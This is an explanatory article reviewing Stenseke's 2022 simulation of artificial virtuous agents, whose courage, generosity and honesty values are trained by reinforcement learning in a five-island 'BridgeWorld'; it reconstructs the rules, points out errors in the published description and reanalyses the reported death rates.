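# Stenseke's Artificial Virtuous Agents in a Multi-Agent Tragedy of the Commons

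## What was Stenseke trying to build, and why had it not been done?

Machine ethics is research on building moral standards into the behaviour of computer programs. Most working programs in the field either follow moral rules or calculate consequences. Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University in Sweden, wanted to build one based on virtue ethics, the family of moral theories that starts from good character. He calls such a program an artificial virtuous agent, or AVA. In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) gave simulated agents trainable character traits and put them in a world where they die unless they help one another. Stenseke (2021) had already worked out the general design in *Artificial virtuous agents*, but had not run it.

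### Virtue ethics and its rivals

Virtue ethics goes back to Plato and Aristotle in Greece and to Confucius and Mencius in China. It focuses on a person's character more than on individual actions. A virtue is a lasting, praiseworthy disposition such as courage, generosity or honesty. Aristotle placed each virtue of character at a mean between two vices. Courage, for example, lies between cowardice and recklessness. Finding the mean in a particular case takes phronesis, or practical wisdom. Aristotle thought the young could not have it, because it requires knowledge of particular situations, which comes only from experience. A child may mean as well as an adult and still not know how to bring about the good result.

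The purpose of all this is eudaimonia, usually translated as "flourishing" or "well-being". Berberich and Diepold (2018) point out in *The Virtuous Machine* that Aristotle meant a life that goes well as a whole, not a pleasant feeling. The distinction matters for machines because a program without feelings could still do well or badly at its function. Eudaimonist versions of virtue ethics define virtues as the traits that help a person flourish, while exemplarist versions, such as Linda Zagzebski's, identify virtues by looking at people we admire.

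A program built on deontology, the ethics of duties and rules, finds the rule that fits the situation and follows it. A consequentialist program lists the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes and picks the action with the highest score. Both procedures are already close to code. Virtue ethics is harder to program. According to the virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse, an action is right if and only if a virtuous agent, acting in character, would do it in the circumstances. A programmer can do little with that test until someone has specified the virtuous agent. Words like "courage" are also hard to program, because they describe and praise at once, and applying them well takes experience that a machine lacks. In 2020 Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty implementations in machine ethics, and according to Stenseke, none focused mainly on virtue ethics.

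Some critics argue that no machine can run virtue ethics, because machines follow rules and virtuous people do not. Stenseke answers with a comparison to the brain. A single neuron follows something close to a simple rule (it fires or it doesn't), yet some 86 billion of them together support conduct that is not rule-following in that narrow sense. An artificial neural network might do the same. That possibility is enough to defeat the critics' argument, though it doesn't show that a network that behaves courageously would understand courage as people do. Stenseke openly gives up on that kind of understanding and aims instead for a program in which something plays the role of a virtue.

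### Learning from reward, and the problem of the commons

Stenseke gets around the missing specification by letting the program acquire its character through practice, using reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent is in some state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward, while the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its way of choosing actions in each state. Actions that brought reward become more likely in similar states later, and actions that brought a loss become less likely. Someone has to decide what earns reward, but doesn't have to tell the agent which action is right. Berberich and Diepold think the method suits virtue ethics better than utilitarianism. Utilitarians also want to maximize something, but learning is not central to their theory.

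For the test, Stenseke chose a tragedy of the commons, a problem that Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. In the classic example, herders share a pasture. Each gets the whole profit from one more cow but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture fails and everybody loses. In Stenseke's version, help is the scarce resource. An agent that could help gains nothing from it at that moment and often loses something, yet any agent may need help later, and a population that refuses to help does badly. The damage builds up over many encounters in which only one side has a choice, whereas the usual public-goods game produces results each round. Stenseke picked this kind of problem because he draws on Peter Danielson and Derek Leben, who both treat morality as a way of getting self-interested individuals to cooperate. He grants that theirs is only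 one account of morality.

### Earlier attempts

The idea of a virtuous machine was about twenty years old when Stenseke wrote his paper. In 2001 K. G. Coleman proposed looking for an "android arete", using the Greek word for excellence. Plato and Aristotle tied excellence to function, so a good knife is sharp and durable because those qualities let it cut. On this view, a machine should have the virtues that suit its job, so a self-driving truck would need different ones from a companion robot in childcare. Coleman also kept Aristotle's structure, in which all of an agent's actions aim at a single end and the virtues are the traits that further it. Stenseke adopted both ideas but still needed a way to program them.

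In *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), Howard and Muntean wanted machines to learn moral patterns from data about how people behave. They planned to breed populations of neural networks, varying the wiring and settings and keeping the networks that solved the most moral problems. Stenseke objects that such a search has infinitely many dimensions, and that Howard and Muntean never settled what counts as a good score. The second problem seems more serious, because Stenseke himself allows that similar searches have worked in well-defined environments, and in ethics people disagree about what a good score is. The only results he found were fragments of an experiment in which networks learned to spot anomalies in moral data, which is much less than building an agent that acts.

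Berberich and Diepold came closer in theory. They name three possible sources of a machine's moral reward: the reactions of others, reflection on its own past actions, and the observation of exemplars. For learning from exemplars, they suggest inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour, infers the reward that would best explain it, and then trains on that reward. They say the major challenge is to specify a eudaimonic reward signal exactly. Stenseke found that their proposal lacked the technical detail needed to build an agent.

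Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, did supply the detail, but for a narrower task. They wrote Zagzebski's theory in formal logic. An agent admires another agent's action if it is pleased and believes that the action had positive total utility. An agent that triggers admiration often enough becomes an exemplar. The learner then looks for a type of action that the exemplar performs in several situations, and generalizes from it. For example, if the exemplar is honest with Jack and with Jill, the learner generalizes to being honest with anyone. In a small test case, a seller in a simulated marketplace truthfully describes one new item and one old item. An observer that already regards the seller as an exemplar derives a form of honesty from this and gives a truthful answer about another item. The computation took 3.6 seconds.

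That run matters for Stenseke's claim to priority. He presents his 2022 agents as, "as far as we know", the first experimental implementation of artificial moral agents based solely on virtue ethics, and he classes the work of Govindarajulu and colleagues as a formalization. Lasquety-Reyes's *Towards Computer Simulations of Virtue Ethics* (2019), which Stenseke does not cite, poses a bigger problem for this claim. It presents a working simulation of temperance, the virtue of moderation in bodily desires. Five agents on a small grid find portions of one, two or three units of food. Three units make an agent ill, and agents punish any other agent they see taking more than one. Hunger, desire, learned rules and social pressure each add or subtract points, and an agent eats if the total is above zero. Over fifty steps, one agent gave up three-unit portions after two illnesses, gave up two-unit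 portions after three tries, and then ate only single units.

Lasquety-Reyes also sketched a simpler scheme that looks much like Stenseke's. Justice is a number, say 75 out of 100, which rises by one when the agent trades honestly and falls by one when it cheats. Each act reinforces the habit behind it, and no reward determines whether the habit is good. The purpose also differed, since Lasquety-Reyes wanted a tool for studying virtue ethics rather than a moral machine. Stenseke's claim therefore looks sound in a narrow form, since none of these predecessors had run a population of agents whose several virtues change under a reward that stands for flourishing. It would not hold if it meant that Stenseke built the first running model of a virtue.

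### Why a reward and not only imitation

Learning from exemplars is attractive because the designer does not have to define goodness, and a machine that copies people with good values should end up with human values. Stenseke sees a problem in choosing the exemplars, since people disagree about who is virtuous. The machine may also copy an exemplar's faults. And the definition of virtue tends to be circular, because virtues are defined as the traits of virtuous people, and virtuous people as those who have the virtues.

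Govindarajulu and colleagues avoid strict circularity because admiration in their system is based on a utility function, but they leave the source of those utilities to future research. Stenseke remarks that consequences seem to drive their model more than virtue does, and he expects the same objection to his own.

Stenseke instead treats eudaimonia as the reward. If a designer defines it as "increase moral good X", then a virtue is any trait that helps the agent increase X. The designer sets this goal, and the agent learns by acting which dispositions serve it. This removes the circularity. Stenseke deliberately leaves the choice of X open, because machines have different jobs and people disagree about what human flourishing is. A poor choice would produce virtues in name only. For example, an agent rewarded for hoarding food will develop traits that make it good at hoarding.

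To make eudaimonia programmable, Stenseke splits it into an e-type, the kind of good the agent pursues, and an e-value, a running measure of how much of that good the agent has gained. The program must be able to identify and measure the e-type, and the agent's actions must be able to raise or lower the e-value. Praise and blame from others would qualify as an e-type, and so would a stock of food.

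Stenseke then brings exemplars back as a supplement. One agent takes another as its moral exemplar if the two share an e-type and the other has the higher e-value. The rule doesn't require a prior notion of a virtuous person, but it works only between programs, because nobody could write down a human's e-type. It can also pick out an agent that was lucky rather than virtuous, so Stenseke suggests also requiring that the exemplar's lead be too large for chance to explain.

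### The design, followed through one call for help

The general design has six parts. Suppose an agent whose e-type is to gain praise and avoid blame hears another agent in the water call for help.

1. The input network classifies what comes in from the environment and passes it to the virtue that the situation concerns, if it concerns one at all. Here it recognizes a matter for courage. Designers could train this network on situations that people have labelled.
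2. The virtue network turns the input into a choice of action. In the simplest case it is a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that multiplies the input x by a weight w, adds a constant b, and outputs 1 ("save") if wx + b > 0 and 0 ("don't save") otherwise. A larger network could choose among many actions. Say that the courage network assesses the risk and the output is "save".
3. The action output carries out the choice, and the agent attempts the rescue.
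4. The outcome network reads the new situation. The other agents have reacted, and the network has to classify their reaction as praise or as blame.
5. The eudaimonic reward system checks the outcome against the e-type. Praise is what this agent pursues, so its e-value goes up.
6. The phronetic learning system, named after phronesis, reinforces the courage network, and a rescue becomes more likely the next time a similar call comes. Blame would have lowered the e-value and made a rescue less likely.

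When the call comes, the agent's current courage determines whether it attempts a rescue. The agent does not work out whether the rescue will earn it praise, and praise only changes its courage afterwards. This is what Stenseke means by saying that character produces the action.

Designers have to decide how much of this loop may change. Letting everything evolve, including the connections and the reward, takes an extreme amount of computation, while an agent in which nothing changes applies fixed rules without learning. Stenseke recommends fixing what the designer already knows and leaving the rest to learning. The agents he ran in 2022 have built-in links from each kind of situation to its virtue, and one adjustable number for each virtue. He is warier of letting the e-type change, because although people do revise their idea of a good life, a machine that did so might drift away from human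 values.

Virtues can also conflict, as when honesty favors telling a painful truth and compassion favors staying silent. Stenseke's simplest solution is for the agent to follow its stronger disposition, so an agent with fairness at 0.6 and selfishness at 0.4 shares its food. This rule always produces an answer, but the answer may not be wise.

### The formal version

In mathematical terms, Stenseke defines an AVA as a list of five items, ⟨S, A, Φ, P, γ⟩:

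- S is the set of states the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions open to it.
- Φ is the eudaimonic reward. Φₐ(s, s′) is what the agent receives when action a takes it from state s to state s′.
- P gives the chances. Pₐ(s, s′) is the probability of arriving in s′ after taking action a in s.
- γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

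The agent's task is to learn a policy π that brings in as much reward as possible over time. For an agent that looks indefinitely far ahead, the best policy π* is

π* = argmax over π of E[ Σ γᵗ Φ(sₜ, aₜ) | π ], with the sum running from t = 0 to infinity.

Here t counts the steps, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the expected value, meaning the average over all chance outcomes if the agent follows π. "Argmax" means the policy with the highest average.

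An invented example shows how γ affects an agent's choice. A rescue reduces the agent's reward by 1 unit today and brings 1 unit of praise on each of the next three days. With γ = 0.9, the total is −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.439, so the agent does better to make the rescue. With γ = 0.2, the total is −1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 = −0.752, so the agent does better not to.

This is a Markov decision process, the standard formal model in reinforcement learning, with Φ as the reward. The five items describe the problem the agent faces, with no reference to virtue. Character comes in only with the policy, as a set of tendencies to act one way or another.

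The formula also has no role for two of the six parts. It takes the state and the reward as given, so the input network doesn't need to recognize a call for courage and the outcome network doesn't need to tell praise from blame. Stenseke suggests that a partially observable version of the model could bring them back. This version adds a set of observations Ω and the probability O of making each observation, given the hidden state and the action just taken. The agent then has to act on an estimate of which situation it is in.

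## How do the agents and their world work?

The agents Stenseke ran in 2022 are much simpler than the general design. Each has three virtue values, for courage, generosity and honesty, which range from −1 (deficiency) to +1 (excess). The agents live in BridgeWorld, a simulated world of five islands. A hundred of them share the central island, where no food grows. Four bridges connect it to the surrounding islands, only one of which has food at any given time. Every agent crosses a bridge each day to look for food, and an agent can die by drowning or starving.

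| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of agents | 100 |
| Chance of falling on the way out | 0.1 |
| Food collected on the right island | 1.25 units |
| Food eaten per day | 1 unit |
| Time between moves of the food | 4 days |
| Starting reserve | 5 units |
| Maximum reserve | 10 units |
| Begging threshold | 0.2 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 |
| Chance of mutation at rebirth | 0.05 |

Stenseke tuned the falling chance and the food value so that drowning and starvation would balance each other. At the start of a run, every agent has random virtue values and an e-value of 0.

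### One day in BridgeWorld

At the start of each day, an agent that doesn't know where the food is asks one random other agent, unless its generosity is 0.5 or more. Stenseke treats agents that generous as too selfless to ask. If the agent being asked has honesty above 0 and knows the location, it tells the truth. If its honesty is below 0, it names a wrong island, whether or not it knows the right one. No agent asks on a day when the food has just moved.

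Each agent then crosses to the island where it expects food, or to a random island if it has no information. An agent falls into the water on one crossing in ten, so about ten agents fall each day. A fallen agent calls for help from the others that crossed the same bridge that day. They respond one at a time, in random order, until one of them attempts a rescue or all of them have refused. For each fallen agent, the simulation draws a stream level (SL), a random number from −1 to +1 that sets how dangerous the rescue is. An agent attempts the rescue if its courage is higher than SL, so someone will try whenever the most courageous agent in the group has courage above SL.

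Another random number between −1 and +1 determines whether the rescue works. Both agents survive if the number is higher than SL and drown if it is lower. Assuming that all numbers in the range are equally likely, the chance of success is (1 − SL)/2. A rescue always works when SL is −1, works half the time when it is 0, and always fails when it is +1. A fallen agent drowns if nobody tries to save it.

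Each agent that reached the right island collects 1.25 units of food, and everyone walks home without risk. After eating, an agent that found food has 0.25 units more than the day before, and one that missed it has one unit less. An agent must therefore find food on four days out of five to break even, but everyone has to guess on the day the food moves. Suppose an agent guesses on that day and knows the location for the next three. It finds food on 3.25 of the four days on average, so it collects 3.25 × 1.25 = 4.06 units and eats 4. An agent that gets no information from others, and guesses at random each day until it finds the food, collects only about 2.4 units, so truthful answers can keep an agent alive.

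Back on the central island, a hungry agent may beg one random other agent for food. If that agent's generosity is above 0, it gives 1.25 units without checking its own reserve. Otherwise, it refuses. Every agent then eats one unit, and any agent that has less than one unit dies. A giver that had less than 2.25 units before giving therefore starves that same day unless another agent feeds it in turn. An agent that never finds or receives food lives for five days on its starting reserve and dies on the sixth.

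In some runs, agents also learn from moral exemplars. The simulation pairs each agent with another at random. Because every agent in a run has the same e-type, the partner counts as an exemplar whenever its e-value is higher, and the agent then copies all the partner's virtue values at once. An agent can build up a high e-value by living a long time as well as by having good habits, and Stenseke left out the safeguard against lucky exemplars that he had suggested in his 2021 design paper. Copying also requires agents to read each other's internal numbers. Stenseke noted in the same paper that agents that could see only each other's behaviour might be unable to pick an exemplar.

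Finally, the simulation replaces agents that die, which keeps the population at 100. A new agent usually gets the average of two random agents' virtue values, so parents with courage 0.6 and −0.2 produce a child with courage 0.2. One time in twenty, it gets random values instead. This is a form of evolution in which agents pass on their character if they survive long enough to become parents, regardless of their e-value. Stenseke had earlier sketched a version in which the agents with the highest e-values would reproduce.

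### Three choices that only one side makes

Stenseke lists the payoffs of the three encounters in a table. F stands for food and D for the danger of drowning, with a plus sign for a gain and a minus sign for a loss.

| Encounter | Choice | Agent that asks | Agent that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking where the food is | Tell the truth | +F | 0 |
| Asking where the food is | Lie | −F | 0 |
| Calling for help | Attempt a rescue | +D | −D |
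| Calling for help | Ignore | −D | 0 |
| Begging for food | Give | +F | −F |
| Begging for food | Ignore | −F | 0 |

Each encounter is like a prisoner's dilemma in which only one prisoner chooses, and that prisoner loses nothing at the time by refusing. In a public-goods game, by contrast, all the players contribute to a shared pot and split the proceeds, so stinginess hurts everybody in the same round. The food is not a commons in Hardin's sense, because the right island feeds any number of visitors without running out.

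Agents don't remember who refused them. An agent that never helps is as likely to get help as one that always does, so generous agents can't protect themselves by turning freeloaders away. Stenseke writes that the population needs some way of suppressing exploiters, but blame is the only thing in the rules that could do so. He also expects freeloaders to exploit selfless agents in a mixed population, but his experiments don't test this because all agents in a population shared the same e-type.

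### How a virtue value decides an action

Stenseke writes each virtue much like the perceptron of the general design, with a threshold ψ in place of the constant b:

f(x) = 1 if wx ≥ ψ, and 0 if wx is lower.

The published version has "≤" in the second case, so an exact tie would give both answers. In practice, an agent simply compares its courage with SL, and its generosity and honesty with zero.

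This makes courage different from the other two virtues. An agent with courage 0.3 accepts every rescue at an SL below 0.3, or 65% of all possible stream levels, and refuses the rest, so a courage value in the middle of the scale produces moderate behaviour. By contrast, an agent with generosity 0.1 gives to every beggar it meets, just like an agent with 0.9, and an agent with −0.1 gives to none. No generosity value makes an agent give only when it has food to spare. The size of the value does affect whether the agent begs or asks for directions, and how much contrary feedback it takes to change the agent's behaviour.

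The honesty scale runs from deceitfulness to truthfulness, so complete truthfulness sits at the end meant to mark an excess. For Aristotle, truthfulness is the mean between the vices of boasting and understatement. Stenseke admits the problem in a footnote, where he calls his version "rather unconventional" and allows that honesty in BridgeWorld may be simply good, with no excess to avoid.

### Rewards and learning

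Stenseke defines two e-types for BridgeWorld:

- **Selfish.** The e-value rises when the agent ignores a call for help or a beggar, and falls when it attempts a rescue or gives food. Telling the truth and lying make no difference, because neither affects the agent's own interests. Stenseke included this e-type for comparison and calls it a "rather inappropriate conception of eudaimonia".
- **Praise/blame.** Agents praise those that tell the truth, attempt rescues and share food, and they blame liars, cowards and the selfish. Praise raises the e-value and blame lowers it. Stenseke chose this reward because people use praise and blame to hold one another responsible and to enforce cooperation.

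The learning system runs each time an agent responds to a question, a call for help or a beggar. If the response raised the agent's e-value, the system reinforces the virtue value behind it by raising a positive value by 0.1 or lowering a negative value by 0.1. If the response lowered the e-value, the system does the reverse.

Suppose an agent with courage 0.3 hears a call for help at SL −0.2. Since 0.3 is higher than −0.2, it attempts the rescue. The rescue succeeds with probability (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6; otherwise both agents drown. If the rescuer survives and has the selfish e-type, its e-value falls and its courage drops to 0.2, so it would now attempt 60% of rescues instead of 65%. If it survives and has the praise/blame e-type, the praise raises its courage to 0.4, and it would attempt 70%.

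The selfish agent loses reward here even though it left the water unharmed, because its reward depends on the kind of act it performed, not on how the act affected it. Likewise, giving lowers a selfish agent's e-value whether its reserve is nearly full or nearly empty.

### Gaps in the published description

Anyone rebuilding the simulation will run into several problems, the most serious of which concerns the rewards. Stenseke announces three e-types but describes only two. He doesn't describe selfish/selfless, which he calls a hybrid in the results and which had the lowest death rate. The journal version has the same gap, and no correction seems to have appeared. Stenseke's doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), summarizes the paper without defining the hybrid.

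Stenseke's 2021 paper describes a selfish e-type, which aims to possess as much of a resource as possible, and a selfless e-type, which aims to give the resource to others, but it doesn't explain how to combine them. Adding them with equal weight wouldn't work, because the selfless reward for giving food would cancel the selfish penalty, and the agent would learn nothing from giving. The hybrid probably favors one e-type or the other depending on the situation, for example by rewarding rescues only in calm water. This is a guess, and other ways of combining the two would produce different agents.

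The formula for begging also seems to be wrong. An agent begs if its "beg factor" (BF) is above the threshold of 0.2. Stenseke prints the formula as

BF = (1 − R/MR) × (generosity + 1)/2,

where R is the agent's reserve and MR is the maximum reserve. He explains that hungrier and more selfish agents are more likely to beg, but the printed formula rises with generosity. Take a hungry, selfish agent with a reserve of 2 and a generosity of −0.8. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the agent doesn't beg. If the second factor is (1 − generosity)/2 instead, the result is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and it does.

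The difference in sign could affect the results. Under the printed formula, a fully selfless agent (generosity +1) begs whenever its reserve is below 8, while an agent at −0.6 or lower never begs, even when starving. With the sign reversed, the fully selfless agent never begs. A population that has learned to be selfless would therefore exchange food constantly under the printed formula and not at all under the reversed one. It is unclear from the paper which version Stenseke's program used.

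Stenseke makes a smaller error in one sentence, where the agent that gives food gains 1.25 units and the beggar loses them. Elsewhere in the paper, the giver correctly loses the units and the beggar gains them.

The learning rule is harder to repair because the sign of an agent's courage value doesn't always match its act. Suppose the agent with courage 0.3 hears a call at SL 0.8 and sensibly refuses, because the rescue would fail nine times out of ten. If others blame it for refusing, its e-value falls. Taken literally, the rule then lowers its courage to 0.2, which makes it less willing to help. Praise can also backfire. An agent with courage −0.3 will still attempt a rescue at SL −0.5, and if others praise it, the literal rule lowers its courage to −0.4.

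A more sensible rule would raise courage whenever a rescue earns praise or a refusal earns blame. Stenseke's program probably works this way, because its learning function takes the act as an input and he reports that the praise/blame reward encouraged recklessness. The literal rule would make that result hard to explain. After a dangerous fall, every agent on the bridge might refuse in turn, and each one with positive courage would lose some. A successful rescue in calm water would raise the courage of one rescuer at most.

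The learning function also takes the size of the event, such as SL, as an input, but Stenseke doesn't explain how it uses this number, since the learning rate alone sets the size of each step. He doesn't specify who blames the agents that ignored a call if the caller has drowned, whether a virtue value stops at +1 when more praise arrives, or whether a reborn agent starts again with an e-value of 0. The code would settle these questions, but Stenseke provides the code and data only on request.

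### What Stenseke left out of the general design

The BridgeWorld agents have no input network, because Stenseke wired each kind of request to its virtue in advance. A call for help goes to courage, a beggar's request to generosity, and a question about food to honesty. The agents don't need an outcome network either, because the simulation supplies the result of each act in a form the reward system can use.

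The agents' virtues also cannot conflict, because each type of input is linked to only one virtue. Stenseke acknowledges that this ignores the problem of conflicting virtues. When a beggar approaches an agent with two units left, generosity could conflict with prudence, but the agents have no prudence, so the agent's response depends only on generosity.

Learning is also narrower in BridgeWorld than in the general model. Stenseke describes its aim as finding the policy that maximizes total e-value over time, which he writes as the general model's sum of rewards without the discount factor γ. But the learning rule doesn't estimate future reward. It changes one number by 0.1 according to the act just done. A BridgeWorld agent therefore can't learn to accept a loss today for the sake of praise later in the week, as an agent in the general model could. A selfish agent also can't learn that the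 neighbour it saves today might pull it out of the water tomorrow.

In 2021 Stenseke also suggested that agents could learn by watching what happens to others, by looking for patterns in a stored record of their own acts, or by trying out imagined situations. The BridgeWorld agents do none of these. They change only by copying an exemplar or in response to their own latest act.

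## Which agents survived best, and why?

Stenseke ran BridgeWorld ten times under each of seven conditions. Each run lasted 1,000 days and had a population of 100 agents of a single type. In the baseline condition, NL (no learning), agents have virtue values but no e-type, so the population's character changes only through death and birth. In the other six, agents have the selfish (S), praise/blame (P/B) or selfish/selfless (S/S) e-type, each with and without moral exemplars (+E).

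Stenseke measured success by the death rate, which is total deaths divided by the number of days, then divided by 5 to make his graphs easier to compare. Multiplying this rate by 5 gives deaths per day, and dividing 100 by deaths per day gives the average lifespan.

| Condition | Mean death rate | Standard deviation | Deaths per day | Average life in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL | 2.452 | 0.508 | 12.3 | 8.2 |
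| S | 3.037 | 0.257 | 15.2 | 6.6 |
| S+E | 4.076 | 0.913 | 20.4 | 4.9 |
| P/B | 2.218 | 0.042 | 11.1 | 9.0 |
| P/B+E | 2.286 | 0.075 | 11.4 | 8.7 |
| S/S | 1.843 | 0.033 | 9.2 | 10.9 |
| S/S+E | 1.803 | 0.026 | 9.0 | 11.1 |

The selfish/selfless agents survived best, although Stenseke never defines their reward. They lost about 9 agents a day, compared with 15 for the selfish agents and 20 for the selfish agents with exemplars. Even in the best populations, agents lived only about 11 days, which gave them little time to learn. But new agents inherit the values their parents learned, so a population can keep learning as its members die. The death rates cover the whole run, including the early days when virtue values were still mostly random, so the gaps between conditions were probably wider by the end.

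Stenseke mentions the division by 5 beneath his graphs but not with the averages over ten runs. Those averages must also be divided by 5, because otherwise the selfish populations would have lost only three agents a day. About ten agents fall into the water every day, and Stenseke reports that selfish agents rescued nobody, so about ten must have drowned. Multiplying three by 5 gives 15 deaths a day, which leaves about five from starvation.

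### Which differences could be chance

Ten runs are enough to separate most of the conditions, but not P/B from NL. Stenseke says that P/B did "marginally better" than NL, but his data don't firmly support even a small advantage. The two means differ by 0.234, and the standard error of that difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is √(0.508²/10 + 0.042²/10), or about 0.16. A gap of about one and a half standard errors could easily be due to chance.

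The S/S result is much stronger. S/S beat NL by 0.609, nearly four standard errors, and beat P/B by 0.375, more than twenty standard errors. The selfish agents did worse than NL by 0.585, a little over three standard errors.

Nearly all the uncertainty about P/B comes from the no-learning (NL) runs, which varied twelve times as much as the P/B runs. The range within one standard deviation of the NL mean is about 10 to 15 deaths a day, so some populations that learned nothing probably did better than every population trained on praise.

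### How much courage saves the most lives

A rescue attempt at stream level s fails with probability (1 + s)/2. A failure kills both agents, so an attempt causes 2 × (1 + s)/2 = 1 + s deaths on average. Leaving the fallen agent in the water results in one death. An attempt therefore saves lives on average only when s is below 0, where it is more likely to succeed than fail.

Now suppose that every agent has the same courage c, and that at least one of them is on the bridge to help. They attempt every rescue with s below c and refuse the rest. Stenseke doesn't calculate how many agents then drown, but it follows from his rules. Averaging over all stream levels from −1 to +1 gives

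drownings per fall = ½ [ ∫ (1 + s) ds from −1 to c + ∫ 1 ds from c to 1 ] = (3 + c²)/4.

For courage, at least, Aristotle's mean is exactly 0 in BridgeWorld, since that value leads to the fewest drownings. With ten falls a day, 7.5 agents drown if courage is 0, about 8.1 if it is −0.5 or +0.5, and ten if it is −1 or +1. A population that always attempts a rescue loses as many agents as one that never does, because always trying saves half of those who fall but each failure also kills a rescuer.

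The formula also implies that at least 7.5 agents a day will drown on average, whatever the population's courage. The S/S+E populations lost about 9 a day to drowning and starvation combined, which is close to that minimum. At either extreme of courage, drowning alone would have killed ten a day. The S/S agents must therefore have ended up between cowardice and recklessness, whatever reward led them there.

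When agents differ in courage, the bravest one on the bridge determines whether anyone attempts a rescue. If nineteen agents with courage −0.6 cross with one at 0.9, 0.95 agents drown per fall. That is the same rate as in a population where everyone is at 0.9, rather than the 0.84 expected from the cautious majority. The brave agent also takes on all the riskiest rescues. At a stream level of 0.8, the other nineteen refuse, and it accepts a rescue that fails nine times out of ten.

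### Why praise barely helped

Stenseke had not expected P/B to do so poorly. He attributes the result partly to praise encouraging reckless rescues and selfless giving in a harsh world. In the NL populations, by contrast, the most self-sacrificing agents tended to die before they could become parents, so their traits became rarer. In the NL run that he plots, average courage was −0.45 and average generosity −0.28 after 1,000 days.

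The rescue formula supports this explanation. Praise rewards a foolish rescue as much as a wise one, so it keeps raising courage even above zero. An agent that drowns in a foolish rescue can't learn from the mistake. If courage ends up at +1, about ten agents drown every day, as many as in the selfish populations. Eight would drown if every NL agent had courage −0.45. The real NL figure was probably somewhat higher, because one new agent in twenty gets random values and a single reckless newcomer can decide for its whole bridge. Even so, natural selection without any reward seems to have produced safer rescuers than praise did.

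The P/B agents must have made up for this by starving less. If ten of their 11.1 daily deaths were drownings, only about one agent a day starved, compared with roughly four in the NL populations. Sharing food is the most likely reason. Honesty probably helped less than one might expect, because praise also raises generosity, and the most generous agents never ask for directions.

### Copying the successful

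Moral exemplars reduced deaths in the S/S populations by about 0.2 a day, but increased them by about 0.3 a day in the P/B populations and about 5 a day in the selfish ones. All three effects are between 2.5 and 3.5 standard errors, so they are probably real. Stenseke observed that exemplars seemed to steady the S/S agents, while the virtue values of the P/B agents fluctuated more.

It makes sense that copying magnifies whatever the reward encourages, because agents copy partners with a higher e-value. P/B agents get a high e-value by earning a lot of praise, as reckless rescuers do, while selfish agents get one by ignoring others over a long period.

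That doesn't explain why the selfish populations got so much worse. They already rescued nobody and shared nothing, so copying could hardly have made them worse in those respects. Lying may have spread. The selfish reward doesn't depend on honesty, but agents copy honesty along with the other virtues, so whether lying or truthfulness spread would depend on whether the agents with the highest e-values happened to be liars or truthful.

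If every agent lied, they would collect an average of 1.25 units each over four days, about half of what they would collect by guessing for themselves. An agent that guesses the right island on the day the food moves collects 5 units over the four days. An agent that guesses wrong asks for directions on each of the next three days, goes to a wrong island every time, and collects nothing.

This would fit the large spread in S+E, where some populations could have become truthful and others deceitful. NL, which also leaves honesty to chance, has the second-largest spread. The spread is small in the P/B populations, where praise trains honesty.

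But chance should spread truthfulness as often as lying, so the hypothesis explains the variation better than it explains the higher average. The damage from lying may also be too small to explain that average. The published rules, followed day by day, give about 18 deaths a day for a population in which nobody rescues or shares and everybody lies, while the S+E populations averaged 20.

A rate of 20 deaths a day is close to what we would expect in a world with no food. An agent that never eats and never gets rescued has a 10% chance of drowning each day and starves on the sixth. It lives for 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ = 4.7 days on average, so a population of 100 would lose about 21 agents a day. Given the spread in S+E, at least one run must have exceeded that rate. Stenseke's program may therefore differ from the rules he published, for example by giving new agents less than five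 units of food. The honesty values from the ten runs would help show whether it does, but he reports only their death rates.

### What a death rate leaves out

Stenseke concedes that the death rate is a crude, utilitarian measure. A designer who relied on it could ignore equality, freedom, respect and justice, which Stenseke thinks matter in their own right, not only because they might reduce deaths. The agents also can't observe the death rate, and outside a simulation a designer might not have such a number either. For some purposes Stenseke would have people judge the machines, so that designers who want to know whether a machine is polite to humans, for instance, should have it talk to humans.

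In the rescue calculation, two populations have the same death rate, yet most people would see a moral difference between them. If nobody ever attempts a rescue, the ten agents that fall each day drown. If everybody always attempts one, five of those ten drown, along with five agents that had crossed safely.

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) evaluated pairs of learning agents on three measures: the total payoff, how equal the payoffs were, and the payoff of the worse-off agent. These measures can rank the same outcomes differently. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both refuse to cooperate get 2 points each. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 1 point and the other gets 4. The second outcome has a higher total, 5 points against 4, but it is less equal and the worse-off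 player gets less.

This happens with learning agents too. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) cite a study by McKee and colleagues in which populations of only altruists earned more in total, but the earnings were distributed less equally. Stenseke could have checked for something similar by comparing the lifespans of agents that often rescued others with those of agents that usually refused.

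### Comparisons that Stenseke didn't make

The biggest gap is mixed populations, where the rescue rules support Stenseke's worry about freeloaders. One selfish agent among 99 that always attempt a rescue would fall in on one day in ten and get out half the time, so its risk of drowning would be 5% a day. The others would face the same 5%, plus roughly another 5% from failed rescues. The freeloader would therefore drown about half as often as the agents that save it, and be just as likely to become a parent on any day it is alive. As its descendants spread, the helpful populations might lose their low death rates.

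In their 2024 study, Tennant and colleagues mixed nine types of agent. Each population had sixteen learners, eight of one type and one of each other type, who played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The types included selfish, utilitarian and rule-following agents, agents rewarded for kindness or equality, and four antisocial ones. Some moral types steered selfish agents towards cooperation. However, the agents in this study chose their partners and could see what each candidate had done last, whereas BridgeWorld agents can do neither.

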